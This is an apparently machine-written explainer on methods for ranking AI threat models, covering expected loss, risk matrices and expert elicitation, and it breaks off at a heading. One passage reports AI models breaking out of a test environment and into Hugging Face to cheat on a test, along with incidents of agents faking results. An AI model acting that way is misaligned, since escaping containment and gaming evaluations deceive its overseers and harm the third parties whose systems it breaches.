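# Methods for ranking AI threat models under deep uncertainty

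## What is being ranked, and why are the probabilities contested?

An AI threat model describes how artificial intelligence could lead to serious harm, including the cause, the pathway and the outcome. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders compare threat models because money and trained researchers are scarce. A funder with ten million dollars has to decide how much to spend on keeping AI away from people who want to build weapons, and how much on making sure AI systems do what their developers intended. Ranking the threats is one way to decide. The methods come from engineering, psychology, economics and policy analysis. They include grids that sort risks by likelihood and severity, structured surveys of specialists, probabilistic models like those nuclear engineers use, scoring systems with explicit weights, and procedures for choosing a policy when people disagree about the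 probabilities.

People rarely agree on the probabilities of AI threats. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their harms arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures, and one that waits may leave people exposed. The evidence is also uneven, and a ranking has to include both threats with many documented cases and threats for which there are only laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theoretical argument.

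### Three classes of threat model

In computer security, a threat model implies an attacker. Some AI risks have no clear attacker, so Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, prefers the term "risk modelling". AI safety researchers mostly use "threat model" in a wider sense. Rohin Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, splits a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build powerful AI, and a risk model, which explains how that AI then causes a catastrophe. This split helps locate disagreements. For example, two researchers may both fear AI that deceives its makers but expect it from different kinds of system, so their probabilities are for different events.

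*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications and found that these often used the same words for different things, so the definitions matter. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately using AI. Misalignment is harm from AI systems pursuing goals that their developers or users did not intend. A structural threat is harm from the way AI changes incentives, competition or power, with no single culprit or malfunction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, divides threats in nearly the same way, according to whether the adversary is the user, the AI system or nobody. It adds a class for harm that AI systems cause by mistake, and notes that real cases will often mix the classes.

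The structural class is the hardest to picture. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because the usual division into misuse and accidents covered only the last step before the harm. They use the example of Europe's railways before 1914. On one reading of the origins of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, and so helped cause a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. As a rough test, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that changing the behaviour of any one person or company barely changes a structural risk.

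Each class had its documented example in 2026. For misuse, Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reported in November that the attackers had used an AI system called exploit_agent. Google's analysts added that such tools gain speed but leave conspicuous traces. Whether the attack was the first depends on how strictly one defines automation, since the public ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) already classed 25 of its 289 reported attacks as run by AI on its own. Either way, the case is good evidence that criminals can hand an operation over to a machine, but weak evidence about catastrophe. A break-in would cause mass death only if several other conditions held, such as that the target's failure kills people and that defenders cannot restore it in time, and the attack provides little evidence about those conditions.

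The misalignment case came in July. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026), two OpenAI models under evaluation left their controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the test. The models pursued a goal by means their developer had not allowed. It was not an isolated case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR, an organisation that studies AI agents, has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

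Still, OpenAI had set the models a hacking task and weakened their usual refusals for it. The goal was a test score, and there was no sign of a longer plan. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. According to its account in *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026), the intrusion reached a limited number of internal datasets and several credentials. A catastrophe would require systems that people could not bring back under control. In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for that, but they relied on evidence published before December 2025, so their judgment may not apply to the July models.

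For structural threats, the labour share serves as an indicator in place of an event. It is the part of economic output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, and the latest US reading is 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). If firms replace workers with AI because their competitors do, income moves from workers to owners without anyone breaking a law or any system malfunctioning, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe list this among their structural mechanisms. But the decline began long before today's AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts a fall from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, with most readings since 2010 already between 54% and 57%. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg (2026), *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, holds that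 the recent productivity gains also predate AI. A lower labour share is not itself a catastrophe, but it could become part of one through its political consequences, which Chin would call a second-order effect. The statistic does not measure how likely those consequences are.

### Expected loss and deep uncertainty

The simplest way to rank such different threats is by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A house with a 1% annual chance of a fire that would cost £200,000 has an expected loss of £2,000 a year. An insurer with ten thousand such houses will pay out close to that amount per house each year, provided the fires are independent. Expected loss cannot forecast the damage from a global catastrophe in this way, because there is only one world and the catastrophe either happens or does not. It is still useful for comparing a small chance of a vast harm with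 a large chance of a modest one.

A fire insurer faces a known risk because long records of past fires supply a probability that everyone accepts. When someone draws a ball from an urn containing red and black balls in an unknown proportion, all parties agree on how the draw works and which colour wins, but they do not know the probability of drawing that colour. Decision theorists call this ambiguity. Deep uncertainty is a worse state, in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the causal model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

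*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes catastrophic AI risks in similar terms, with both the structure of the scenarios and the values of their key parameters in dispute. It concludes that the field needs better quantitative models. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) is warier of numbers, arguing that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under such conditions. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Jackson and colleagues think building a model is worthwhile even before anyone fills in the numbers, since it exposes assumptions and gaps.

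### Where the disagreement comes from

The probabilities are contested largely because no AI catastrophe on the scale at issue has occurred, so there are no base rates, or records of how often such an event has happened. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s. In the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, they broke a severe accident down into smaller failures that they could observe, gave each a probability, and combined these into a probability for the whole accident. Jackson and colleagues doubt that this method transfers to AI without major changes. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor fails, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

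Lesser incidents can be counted, but the counts are misleading. *AI Hacking Incidents* lists 80 attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, but warns that it counts published reports, so it includes only attacks that someone noticed and wrote up. Of the 289 attacks in total, 201 have only one independent publisher. Jackson and colleagues point out that as attackers come to use AI routinely, researchers will increasingly lack a comparison group of attacks without AI, which they need to measure what AI adds.

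People also hold rival causal models, and new evidence often fits all of them. Shah and colleagues assume that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. If so, developers can test their safety measures on each generation of systems and correct them before the next. Someone who expects a jump will give misalignment a higher probability, because the first serious failure might leave no time for correction. That person will see the break-in at Hugging Face as a small sample of worse to come, while someone who expects gradual progress will see it as an early warning that did little damage. The fall in the labour share raises the same difficulty. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree about how much of the fall to attribute to weaker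 bargaining power, automation and changes in how businesses record their income. Someone who blames automation has reason to expect AI to deepen the fall, while someone who blames record-keeping will think that part of the harm never happened.

Even if people agreed fully about causes and probabilities, they would still need a common unit for comparing harms. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, concerns risks of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Treating those two thresholds as equivalent would value a life at $20 million, though the law does not claim to set an exchange rate. Chin gives two examples of harm that would count as catastrophic: the deaths of several million people, and a severe breakdown of the world's social and political order. Calculating expected loss requires equating such a breakdown with some number of deaths. There is no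 obvious number, and choosing one involves a moral judgement as well as an empirical one.

### Largest, most urgent, most worth working on

People who seem to disagree about ranking are sometimes answering different questions. The largest threat is the one with the highest expected loss. Urgency depends on when the chance to act runs out, so a moderate threat due next year can be more urgent than a larger one twenty years away. How much good extra work does also depends on tractability, meaning how much of a threat an additional unit of work would remove.

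Readers could easily mistake the DeepMind paper's priorities for a ranking of dangers. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse and misalignment and leave aside structural risks, which they call a much bigger category and one much harder for an AI developer to address, because the remedies often require new norms or institutions. They also find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers could quickly add to the way they already build systems. This division of labour is sensible for a company, but a government that copied the list would be misreading it if it assumed the omitted risks were smaller.

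Work to reduce the largest threat can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for making AI systems pursue intended goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an aligned system can still do great damage when used by someone with bad aims. They think the conflict is avoidable in principle, but a ranking by size alone does not show it.

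### An invented example

The figures below are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic. Suppose an analyst considers one threat of each class over the same period.

| Threat | Probability | Size of harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 6% | 2 million deaths | 120,000 deaths |
| Misalignment | 4% | 800 million deaths | 32 million deaths |
| Structural | 30% | judged equivalent to 50,000 deaths | equivalent to 15,000 deaths |

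Misalignment ranks first by expected loss, misuse second and the structural threat last. Ranking by probability alone reverses the order. Unlike the others, the last row also relies on a disputed conversion of lost income and lost political power into deaths. An analyst who puts a high value on self-government will get a far larger figure than one who counts only the early deaths that poverty causes, and some people would refuse to convert at all.

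Now let the parties disagree about misalignment. The most sceptical of them puts its probability at 0.01% and the most worried at 10%, a thousandfold spread, and specialists' answers to surveys do scatter widely. The expected loss then runs from 80,000 deaths to 80 million. To find where the order changes, divide the expected loss of misuse by the size of the misalignment harm:

120,000 ÷ 800,000,000 = 0.00015, or 0.015%.

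Misalignment ranks first above this break-even probability, and misuse ranks first below it. Nearly the whole range lies above it. Even on a logarithmic scale, which gives each tenfold step the same width, only about 6% of the range lies below. Estimates of 0.1% and 10% differ by a factor of a hundred but produce the same ranking. Moving from 0.01% to 0.02% only doubles the probability, yet it reverses the top two places.

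The lower places in the ranking change more easily. The expected loss from misuse is eight times that from the structural threat, so an analyst who judged the structural harm equivalent to more than 400,000 deaths, instead of 50,000, would rank it above misuse. The order would also reverse if the structural estimate stayed the same and the probability of misuse fell from 6% to below 0.75%. In this example, a moderate disagreement about how to value lost income and power can change the ranking, while a hundredfold disagreement about the probability of misalignment could not.

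Misalignment ranks first only if the other figures stay fixed and everyone's probability falls inside the range. A critic who thinks no pathway to a misalignment catastrophe exists would put its probability far below 0.01%, and so would rank misuse first. The ranking also depends heavily on the figure of 800 million deaths. With 8 million deaths instead, the break-even probability rises to 1.5%, and two people who put the probability of misalignment at 1% and 4% would disagree about which threat is largest.

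## Do risk matrices put AI threats in the right order?

Ranking by expected loss requires a probability and a death toll for each threat, and people dispute both. With a risk matrix, an assessor only has to place each threat in a likelihood category and a severity category, then read the priority off the cell where the two meet. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found such grids in terrorism analysis, highway construction, climate policy and corporate risk management, often because national or international standards had encouraged them. Little research had tested whether they improved decisions. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe how weather forecasters around the world increasingly use them to issue warnings, sometimes with perverse results.

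### Scoring the three threats

To build a five-by-five matrix, a designer divides likelihood and severity into five levels each, numbered 1 to 5. The designer then picks a formula that turns the two numbers into a score; the most common one multiplies them. The designer also colours the cells, usually green for acceptable risks, yellow for risks to monitor or reduce, and red for risks that demand action. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) describes a survey of English hospitals in which 99 of the 100 that replied used a five-by-five grid with multiplied scores. Even so, they had 28 different matrices between them, because they drew the colour boundaries in different places.

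The invented example from the previous section needs a grid of its own. Suppose the designer chooses these levels:

| Level | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1% | no deaths |
| 2 | 1–5% | up to 100 deaths |
| 3 | 5–20% | 100 to 10,000 deaths |
| 4 | 20–50% | 10,000 to 1 million deaths |
| 5 | over 50% | over 1 million deaths |

The structural threat has a 30% probability and a size equivalent to 50,000 deaths, so it rates 4 on both scales and scores 4 × 4 = 16. Misuse, at 6% and 2 million deaths, scores 3 × 5 = 15. Misalignment, at 4% and 800 million deaths, scores 2 × 5 = 10.

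This ranking is the exact reverse of the order by expected loss. The threat with 32 million expected deaths comes last, and the one with the equivalent of 15,000 comes first. Settling the dispute about misalignment would not correct the order, because even the 10% probability given by the most worried party in the example raises the score only to 15, still below the structural threat's. A worse catastrophe would not change the ranking either, because an outcome that killed everyone alive would also be rated severity level 5.

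### Why the order comes out wrong

Most of the problem here comes from the top severity level, which covers everything above 1 million deaths. A harm that kills 2 million people and one that kills 800 million both score 5, although the second is 400 times larger. Cox calls this range compression. It is just as common when severity is measured in money. *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, discusses an oil-industry grid whose top category starts at $20 million. That grid puts a $20 million loss in the same category as a $50 billion loss, which is roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP.

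Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Each cell covers too wide a range of risks. In the example, the cell that holds the structural threat covers expected losses from 2,000 deaths (20% of 10,000) to 500,000 (50% of 1 million). The cell that holds misalignment covers 10,000 to 400 million, if the worst case is the death of all eight billion people. These ranges overlap, so someone who knew only the two cells could not tell which threat was larger, yet one cell scores 16 and the other 10.

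Overlap like this between cells leads to misranking. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021), which catalogues 24 problems, repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably count as frequent, but the small spill has negligible severity and gets a medium risk rating, while the large spill gets a high one. Over a week, the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much fuel as the large spill.

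Cox's most damaging result is that a matrix can do worse than chance when the frequency of hazards falls as their severity rises. Suppose a two-by-two grid has scales that run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with a frequency of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 falls in the low cell, and its risk, the product of the two, is 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is high on one scale, so the matrix rates it medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Every hazard in the low cell has a risk of at least 0.125, and every hazard in a medium cell has less. The matrix therefore misorders every pair of one low and one medium hazard, while tossing a coin would order half of them correctly on average.

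The AI example has the same pattern, with the most likely threat the least severe and the least likely the most severe, and the matrix puts all three pairs in the wrong order. There are reasons to expect this pattern in real lists of threats too. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that managers work hardest at making the most serious hazards rare. The pattern is also to be expected with AI because a threat that was both frequent and catastrophic would already have killed a great many people.

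Vatanpour and colleagues tested whether the effect matters outside a constructed case. Using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996, they placed twelve infections that patients can catch from donated blood, such as HIV and hepatitis B, on a matrix with logarithmic scales. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. The matrix showed range compression, with risks in the low-risk category differing by a factor of 1,000. But it ranked the medium-risk infections correctly above the low-risk ones, and an inversion appeared only after the researchers added hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. A negative correlation therefore makes misranking possible but not certain, and much depends on the scales.

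### The one consistent three-by-three grid

Cox then set out three conditions that a matrix must meet for its colours to be trustworthy. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains them and works through the proofs. Weak consistency means that every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell. Betweenness means that a risk whose probability and severity both rise cannot pass from green to red without crossing some intermediate colour. Consistent colouring means that equal risks get the same colour, and Cox requires it only for red and green because no grid can achieve it throughout.

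On a chart with severity along the bottom and probability up the side, points with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because if the severity doubles, the probability has to halve. The edges of a risk matrix's cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve has to cut through cells, and each cell it crosses contains both higher and lower expected losses than those on the curve.

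If a green cell shared an edge with a red one, some green risks would be larger than some red ones, because the equal-risk curve through the middle of that edge would have part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Weak consistency rules this out, so a matrix needs at least three colours. For a similar reason, no cell in the left column or the bottom row can be red. The curve for a small enough risk passes through every cell in that column and row, including the green cell in the corner where they meet.

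For a grid of three equal levels on each scale, only one colouring survives:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | green | yellow | red |
| Medium probability | green | yellow | yellow |
| Low probability | green | green | green |

A four-by-four grid also has one consistent colouring, and Krisper gives one of the two that exist for a five-by-five grid.

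In the three-by-three grid, every red risk is larger than every green one. With both scales running from 0 to 1, no green risk can exceed 1/3, and no red risk can be smaller than 4/9. But the grid doesn't rank the three threats in the AI example. Each has a probability below one third, so all three fall in the bottom row, which is entirely green. The colouring is correct in the sense that a 4% chance of the worst outcome on the scale is a small risk compared with a near-certainty of it, but it doesn't help a funder choose among unlikely catastrophes.

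### Numbering, limits and formulas

Much of the order in a risk matrix comes from choices unrelated to the risks. Thomas and colleagues show this with a published example about a crew that loses fluid while drilling a well. The crew could suffer severe fluid losses (a 40% chance, costing $1–5 million), lose control of the well (10%, $5–20 million) or have a blowout (5%, over $20 million). Each outcome's score is its likelihood level multiplied by its severity level. On a six-by-six grid with 6 as the worst level, the outcomes score 20, 15 and 12, so the blowout ranks last. Some designers instead make 1 the worst level and give priority to the lowest score. The outcomes then score 6, 8 and 5, so the blowout ranks first, although no estimate has changed. If a blowout costs $50 million, the figure that Thomas and colleagues use, its expected loss is $2.5 million, about twice that of either other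 outcome.

The same thing happens to the AI threats. In the table below, every row except the last uses the same cells. The weighted sum follows a US Army example in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011), where the printed scores equal 0.4 times the likelihood number plus 0.6 times the severity number. Wall found no guidance on which formula to use and no justification for the weights.

| Scoring rule | Structural | Misuse | Misalignment | Comes first |
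|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, 5 is worst | 16 | 15 | 10 | Structural |
| Multiply, 1 is worst, lowest score first | 4 | 3 | 4 | Misuse |
| Add, 5 is worst | 8 | 8 | 7 | Structural and misuse tie |
| Weighted sum, 5 is worst | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | Misuse |
| Expected loss (deaths or equivalent) | 15,000 | 120,000 | 32 million | Misalignment |

The limits between categories affect the ranking just as much. Thomas and colleagues stretched and shrank the categories in the drilling example, one scale at a time and with both ways of numbering, and the ranking changed in three of the four tests. In the AI example, moving the line between likelihood levels 3 and 4 from 20% to 35% lowers the structural threat's score to 12 and puts misuse on top. Moving the line between levels 2 and 3 from 5% to 3% raises misalignment's score to 15, level with misuse. No principle favours 20% over 35%, and a designer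 who knew roughly where the threats lay could choose limits that gave the ranking they wanted.

People who publish risk matrices have largely ignored these problems. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* reports that Thomas and colleagues narrowed 527 petroleum-engineering papers that mentioned risk matrices to the 30 that recommended them as best practice and showed one in use. All 30 broke at least one of Cox's conditions, and five numbered their levels starting from the worst. The sample includes only advocates, so it may not represent the whole industry. It also doesn't show that faulty matrices led to worse decisions, since a company might draw a bad matrix and then ignore it.

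### Different assessors, different cells

*Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) found that people disagree widely about where to place a hazard in the grid. According to Jensen and colleagues, the study gave students basic instruction in a five-by-five matrix and asked them to rate three photographs of public places with unprotected edges, where a fall could kill. The ratings were neither accurate nor consistent with one another. Ball and Watt report that the ratings still varied widely after the assessors had taken time to reflect. These were ordinary physical hazards, visible in a photograph, so it would be surprising if people agreed more about AI systems that do not exist yet.

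Verbal labels add to the confusion. One of the oil-industry papers defined "frequent" as more than once a year, and another defined it as more than once in ten years. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. In six of the papers that plotted enough risks for a count, 83% of the likelihood ratings but only 52% of the severity ratings fell in the middle of the range. This habit would be harmful in rating AI threats because the extreme categories are the ones that matter.

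Krisper also points out that a cell doesn't record how unsure the assessor was. In the example, estimates for misalignment run from 0.01% to 10%, which covers three of the five likelihood levels. The assessor has to pick one level, and the entry then looks the same as one for a threat whose probability everyone accepts.

### The case for logarithmic scales

Defenders of matrices can fairly reply that the grid in the example was a bad one. Multiplying the numbers makes sense if the levels rise in roughly equal steps, and as Jensen and colleagues explain, a designer whose levels each stand for about ten times the one before should add them. The reason is that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

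log(probability × severity) = log(probability) + log(severity).

A logarithmic scale also resolves one of Krisper's main objections, that the numbers on a matrix only show order, so multiplying 4 by 4 means no more than multiplying "likely" by "severe". The level numbers on a logarithmic scale are exponents, so adding them is valid.

The defence can be tested on a matrix where each level covers a factor of ten. Likelihood runs from level 1 (0.01–0.1%) to level 4 (10–100%), and severity runs from level 1 (1–10 deaths) to level 10 (1–10 billion), so no death toll exceeds the top level. The structural threat now scores 4 + 5 = 9, misuse 3 + 7 = 10 and misalignment 3 + 9 = 12, which is the right order.

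The matrix ranks the threats correctly only because its severity scale continues past 1 million deaths. If level 7 covered everything above 1 million, misalignment's score would drop to 10 and tie with misuse. Small differences in score are also unreliable. Each cell covers a tenfold range of both probability and severity, so expected losses within a cell can differ by a factor of 100, and the ranges for cells whose scores differ by one overlap. Only a gap of two or more points guarantees the order. The gap between misalignment and misuse is large enough, but misuse and the structural threat are in the right order partly by luck.

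The logarithmic grid also works better when the probabilities are disputed. Across the disputed range, misalignment scores between 10 and 12, so its lowest score ties with misuse. The tie is a reasonable summary of the sceptic's position, in which the expected losses are 80,000 and 120,000 deaths.

However, a small change to a borderline rating can still have a large effect. The car industry's safety standard already adds up ranks on roughly logarithmic scales, and Krisper notes that lowering one borderline rating by a level can halve the development effort required of a manufacturer. An assessor who can state the probability and the death toll to the nearest factor of ten could also multiply them directly, without a grid. Krisper would replace matrices with ranges and probability distributions, and Thomas and colleagues compare matrices to bloodletting, which doctors were right to criticise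 even before they had a better treatment. But people cannot agree on a distribution for AI threats, and a mixed group may be able to agree on nothing more precise than a factor of ten.

### A redesigned matrix

Even a well-built matrix fails if people misread it. Many matrices have levels that rise by a constant factor but are labelled 1 to 5, so readers may think that level 4 is twice as bad as level 2. In the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of emergencies the country might face, each likelihood level stood for a probability five times that of the level below. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a different design would help, using the register's 2017 edition as a model.

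In the first experiment, 1,426 people, representative of the UK population by age and sex, saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, a "logarithmic" one whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two risks a flood-defence scheme had reduced more. The average score for each format was between 7.2 and 7.8. People who saw the logarithmic matrix scored slightly higher than those who read the text, while the other two matrices showed no significant advantage over text.

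The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw levels numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, although the instructions told everyone that each level was five times the last. The second set of labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, and the gain persisted when the researchers left out questions whose answers were visible in the labels. The shape of the cells mattered much less, and scores did not differ significantly between the logarithmic and standard grids. People may not have needed a grid at all, since readers of plain text with the second set of labels and a separate key averaged 10.91, compared with 10.32 for readers of a standard matrix with the same labels and key.

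According to the Winton Centre's leaflet about the design, *Which risk should I fix?*, the 2020 National Risk Register adopted the new shape, and people who used the full redesign got about 11 of the 18 questions right. That is an improvement, but they still got about seven wrong on a task that showed only one or two risks. Both experiments tested whether people could read a matrix on which the researchers had already placed the risks. Better labels cannot correct a badly chosen scale. If the designer of the AI example renumbered its levels 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 and multiplied, the structural threat and misuse would tie at 15,625, and misalignment would come last with 3,125.

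### Where AI practice uses them

AI rules and standards define risk using the same two components as a risk matrix. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, uses much the same definition. Neither requires a matrix. Companies that sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and one format they may use is a matrix that pairs a likelihood label with an impact label.

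ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk management, builds on the general standard ISO 31000. Thomas and colleagues report that the 2009 edition of ISO 31000's companion volume on techniques rated risk matrices "strongly applicable" to identifying and analysing risks. The International Organization for Standardization also acknowledged, in a list quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, that ratings vary a good deal between raters, that several low risks cannot be added up into a medium one, and that it is difficult to compare levels of risk across different kinds of consequence. Ranking a structural threat against a misuse threat requires that last comparison.

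AI developers' safety frameworks mostly contain no explicit risk matrix, but they rely on similar judgments. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks a dangerous capability only if the risk is plausible and severe, among other conditions. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Plausibility requires an identifiable causal pathway but no minimum probability. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement all met the conditions, and the framework does not rank them against one another. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also built their frameworks around capability thresholds.

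These thresholds avoid the false precision of a score. They are also harder to challenge, because an outsider cannot see how likely the company thought each harm was, or which threats it considered and left out. Wall argues that colours and scores mean nothing unless they reflect how much the decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome. In a company's framework the decision-maker is the company, and most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no say in its preferences.

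### Screening threats and dividing money

A matrix is most defensible as a first screening. A government office with two hundred suggested AI risks cannot model them all, and a logarithmic grid would let it set aside those that are small on any reasonable estimate. Since low likelihood ratings are the least trustworthy, the office should keep for further analysis every threat that could reach the top severity levels, whatever its score. The grid can also record the reasons for each rating. If an assessor has to write down why misalignment belongs at 1–5%, a colleague can dispute the explanation, and a year later both can check whether new evidence should change the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues similarly defend matrices as a way to start a discussion, but not to make the decision.

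Most matrices cannot order catastrophic threats, because those threats fall in the rare and severe corner, where the cells are widest. No matrix can show how to divide a budget. A funder who split ten million dollars in proportion to the original scores would give $3.9 million to the structural threat, $3.7 million to misuse and $2.4 million to misalignment, and nothing in the method would justify those sums. Cox concluded that the categories of a matrix cannot support an effective allocation of resources. The example shows one reason, which is that a funder who chose projects by their effect on the scores could favor one that averts far less harm. Halving the probability of misalignment from 4% to 2% would avert 16 million expected deaths but leave its score at 10. Cutting the probability of the structural threat from 30% to 19% would avert the equivalent of 5,500 expected deaths and lower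 its score from 16 to 12.

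## How should expert judgments be collected and combined?

People supply both the likelihood ratings in a risk matrix and the probabilities in a calculation of expected loss. Nuclear engineers, volcanologists and doctors who study rare diseases often have to act on little data, so they use expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from specialists. Whoever runs an elicitation must decide which experts to ask, how to word the questions, whether the experts talk to each other, and how to combine their answers. Some of these decisions can change the result by a factor of ten or more.

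### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire privately, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually with reasons. The experts may then revise their answers, and the coordinator repeats the process for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. Because the answers are anonymous, prominent experts have less influence over the others. However, some experts will move towards the middle of the group's answers only because they have seen them, so agreement in the last round doesn't show that the group has become more accurate.

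The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a facilitated discussion to Delphi. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried it on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many turtles would be stranded and on how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C. They assigned 76 participants at random to eight groups. Each person first investigated a question alone and then gave four answers:

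1. the lowest plausible value;
2. the highest plausible value;
3. a best estimate;
4. how confident they were, as a percentage, that the truth lay between the lowest and highest values.

This format reduces overconfidence, partly because people have to think about the extremes. The participants then saw and discussed their group's answers and made a second private estimate, and the researchers combined these mathematically. When compared with the true values, the pooled estimates were more accurate than individual ones almost every time, and the second round had improved both. Part of the improvement came from clearing up questions that people had read differently.

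*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* explains that IDEA's facilitators seek a shared understanding of the terms, not consensus, and keep scores anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure. This suits AI threats, since two well-informed people can still give very different numbers after a long discussion.

The Sheffield framework, SHELF, aims for agreement. Experts first write down their own judgments, and a facilitator fits a probability distribution to each person's answers and shows them all to the group. After discussing the differences, the experts agree on one distribution, which should be what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* calls this behavioural combination, as opposed to mathematical combination, which uses a formula. A group can account for things a formula would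 miss, such as three members relying on the same study, but a forceful speaker can sway the result. For AI catastrophe, the group would have to agree on how much an impartial observer should trust theoretical arguments, which is one of the main things in dispute.

### Cooke's classical model

The simplest way to combine judgments mathematically is to give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a test, using a procedure described in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026). Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers but they don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they believe the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide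 the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answer will fall in these bins about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

To measure how far an expert departs from this pattern, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of seed questions, p is the share of true values that should fall in a bin, s is the share that did, and the sum runs over the four bins. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

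Two invented experts, Ana and Ben, each answer 20 seed questions. The true values fall in Ana's four bins 2, 8, 8 and 2 times, close to the ideal of 1, 9, 9 and 1, which gives her a T of 1.8 and a calibration score of 0.62. Ben's counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so the true value falls outside his 90% range eight times instead of the expected two or so. His T is 12.4 and his calibration score is 0.006.

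An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. The information score is the average, over all seed questions, of

Σ p ln(p/r),

where r is the fraction of the question's whole range that a bin covers. The whole range runs from a little below the lowest value to a little above the highest, counting every expert's answers and the truth. If Ana's 90% ranges always cover the middle tenth of the whole range, her information score is 1.76. If Ben's cover only the middle twentieth, his is 2.38.

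An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. Ana's product is 1.09 and Ben's is 0.014, so Ana gets 99% of the weight even though Ben's ranges are half as wide. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives this average the highest score when it is scored as though it were another expert.

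### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

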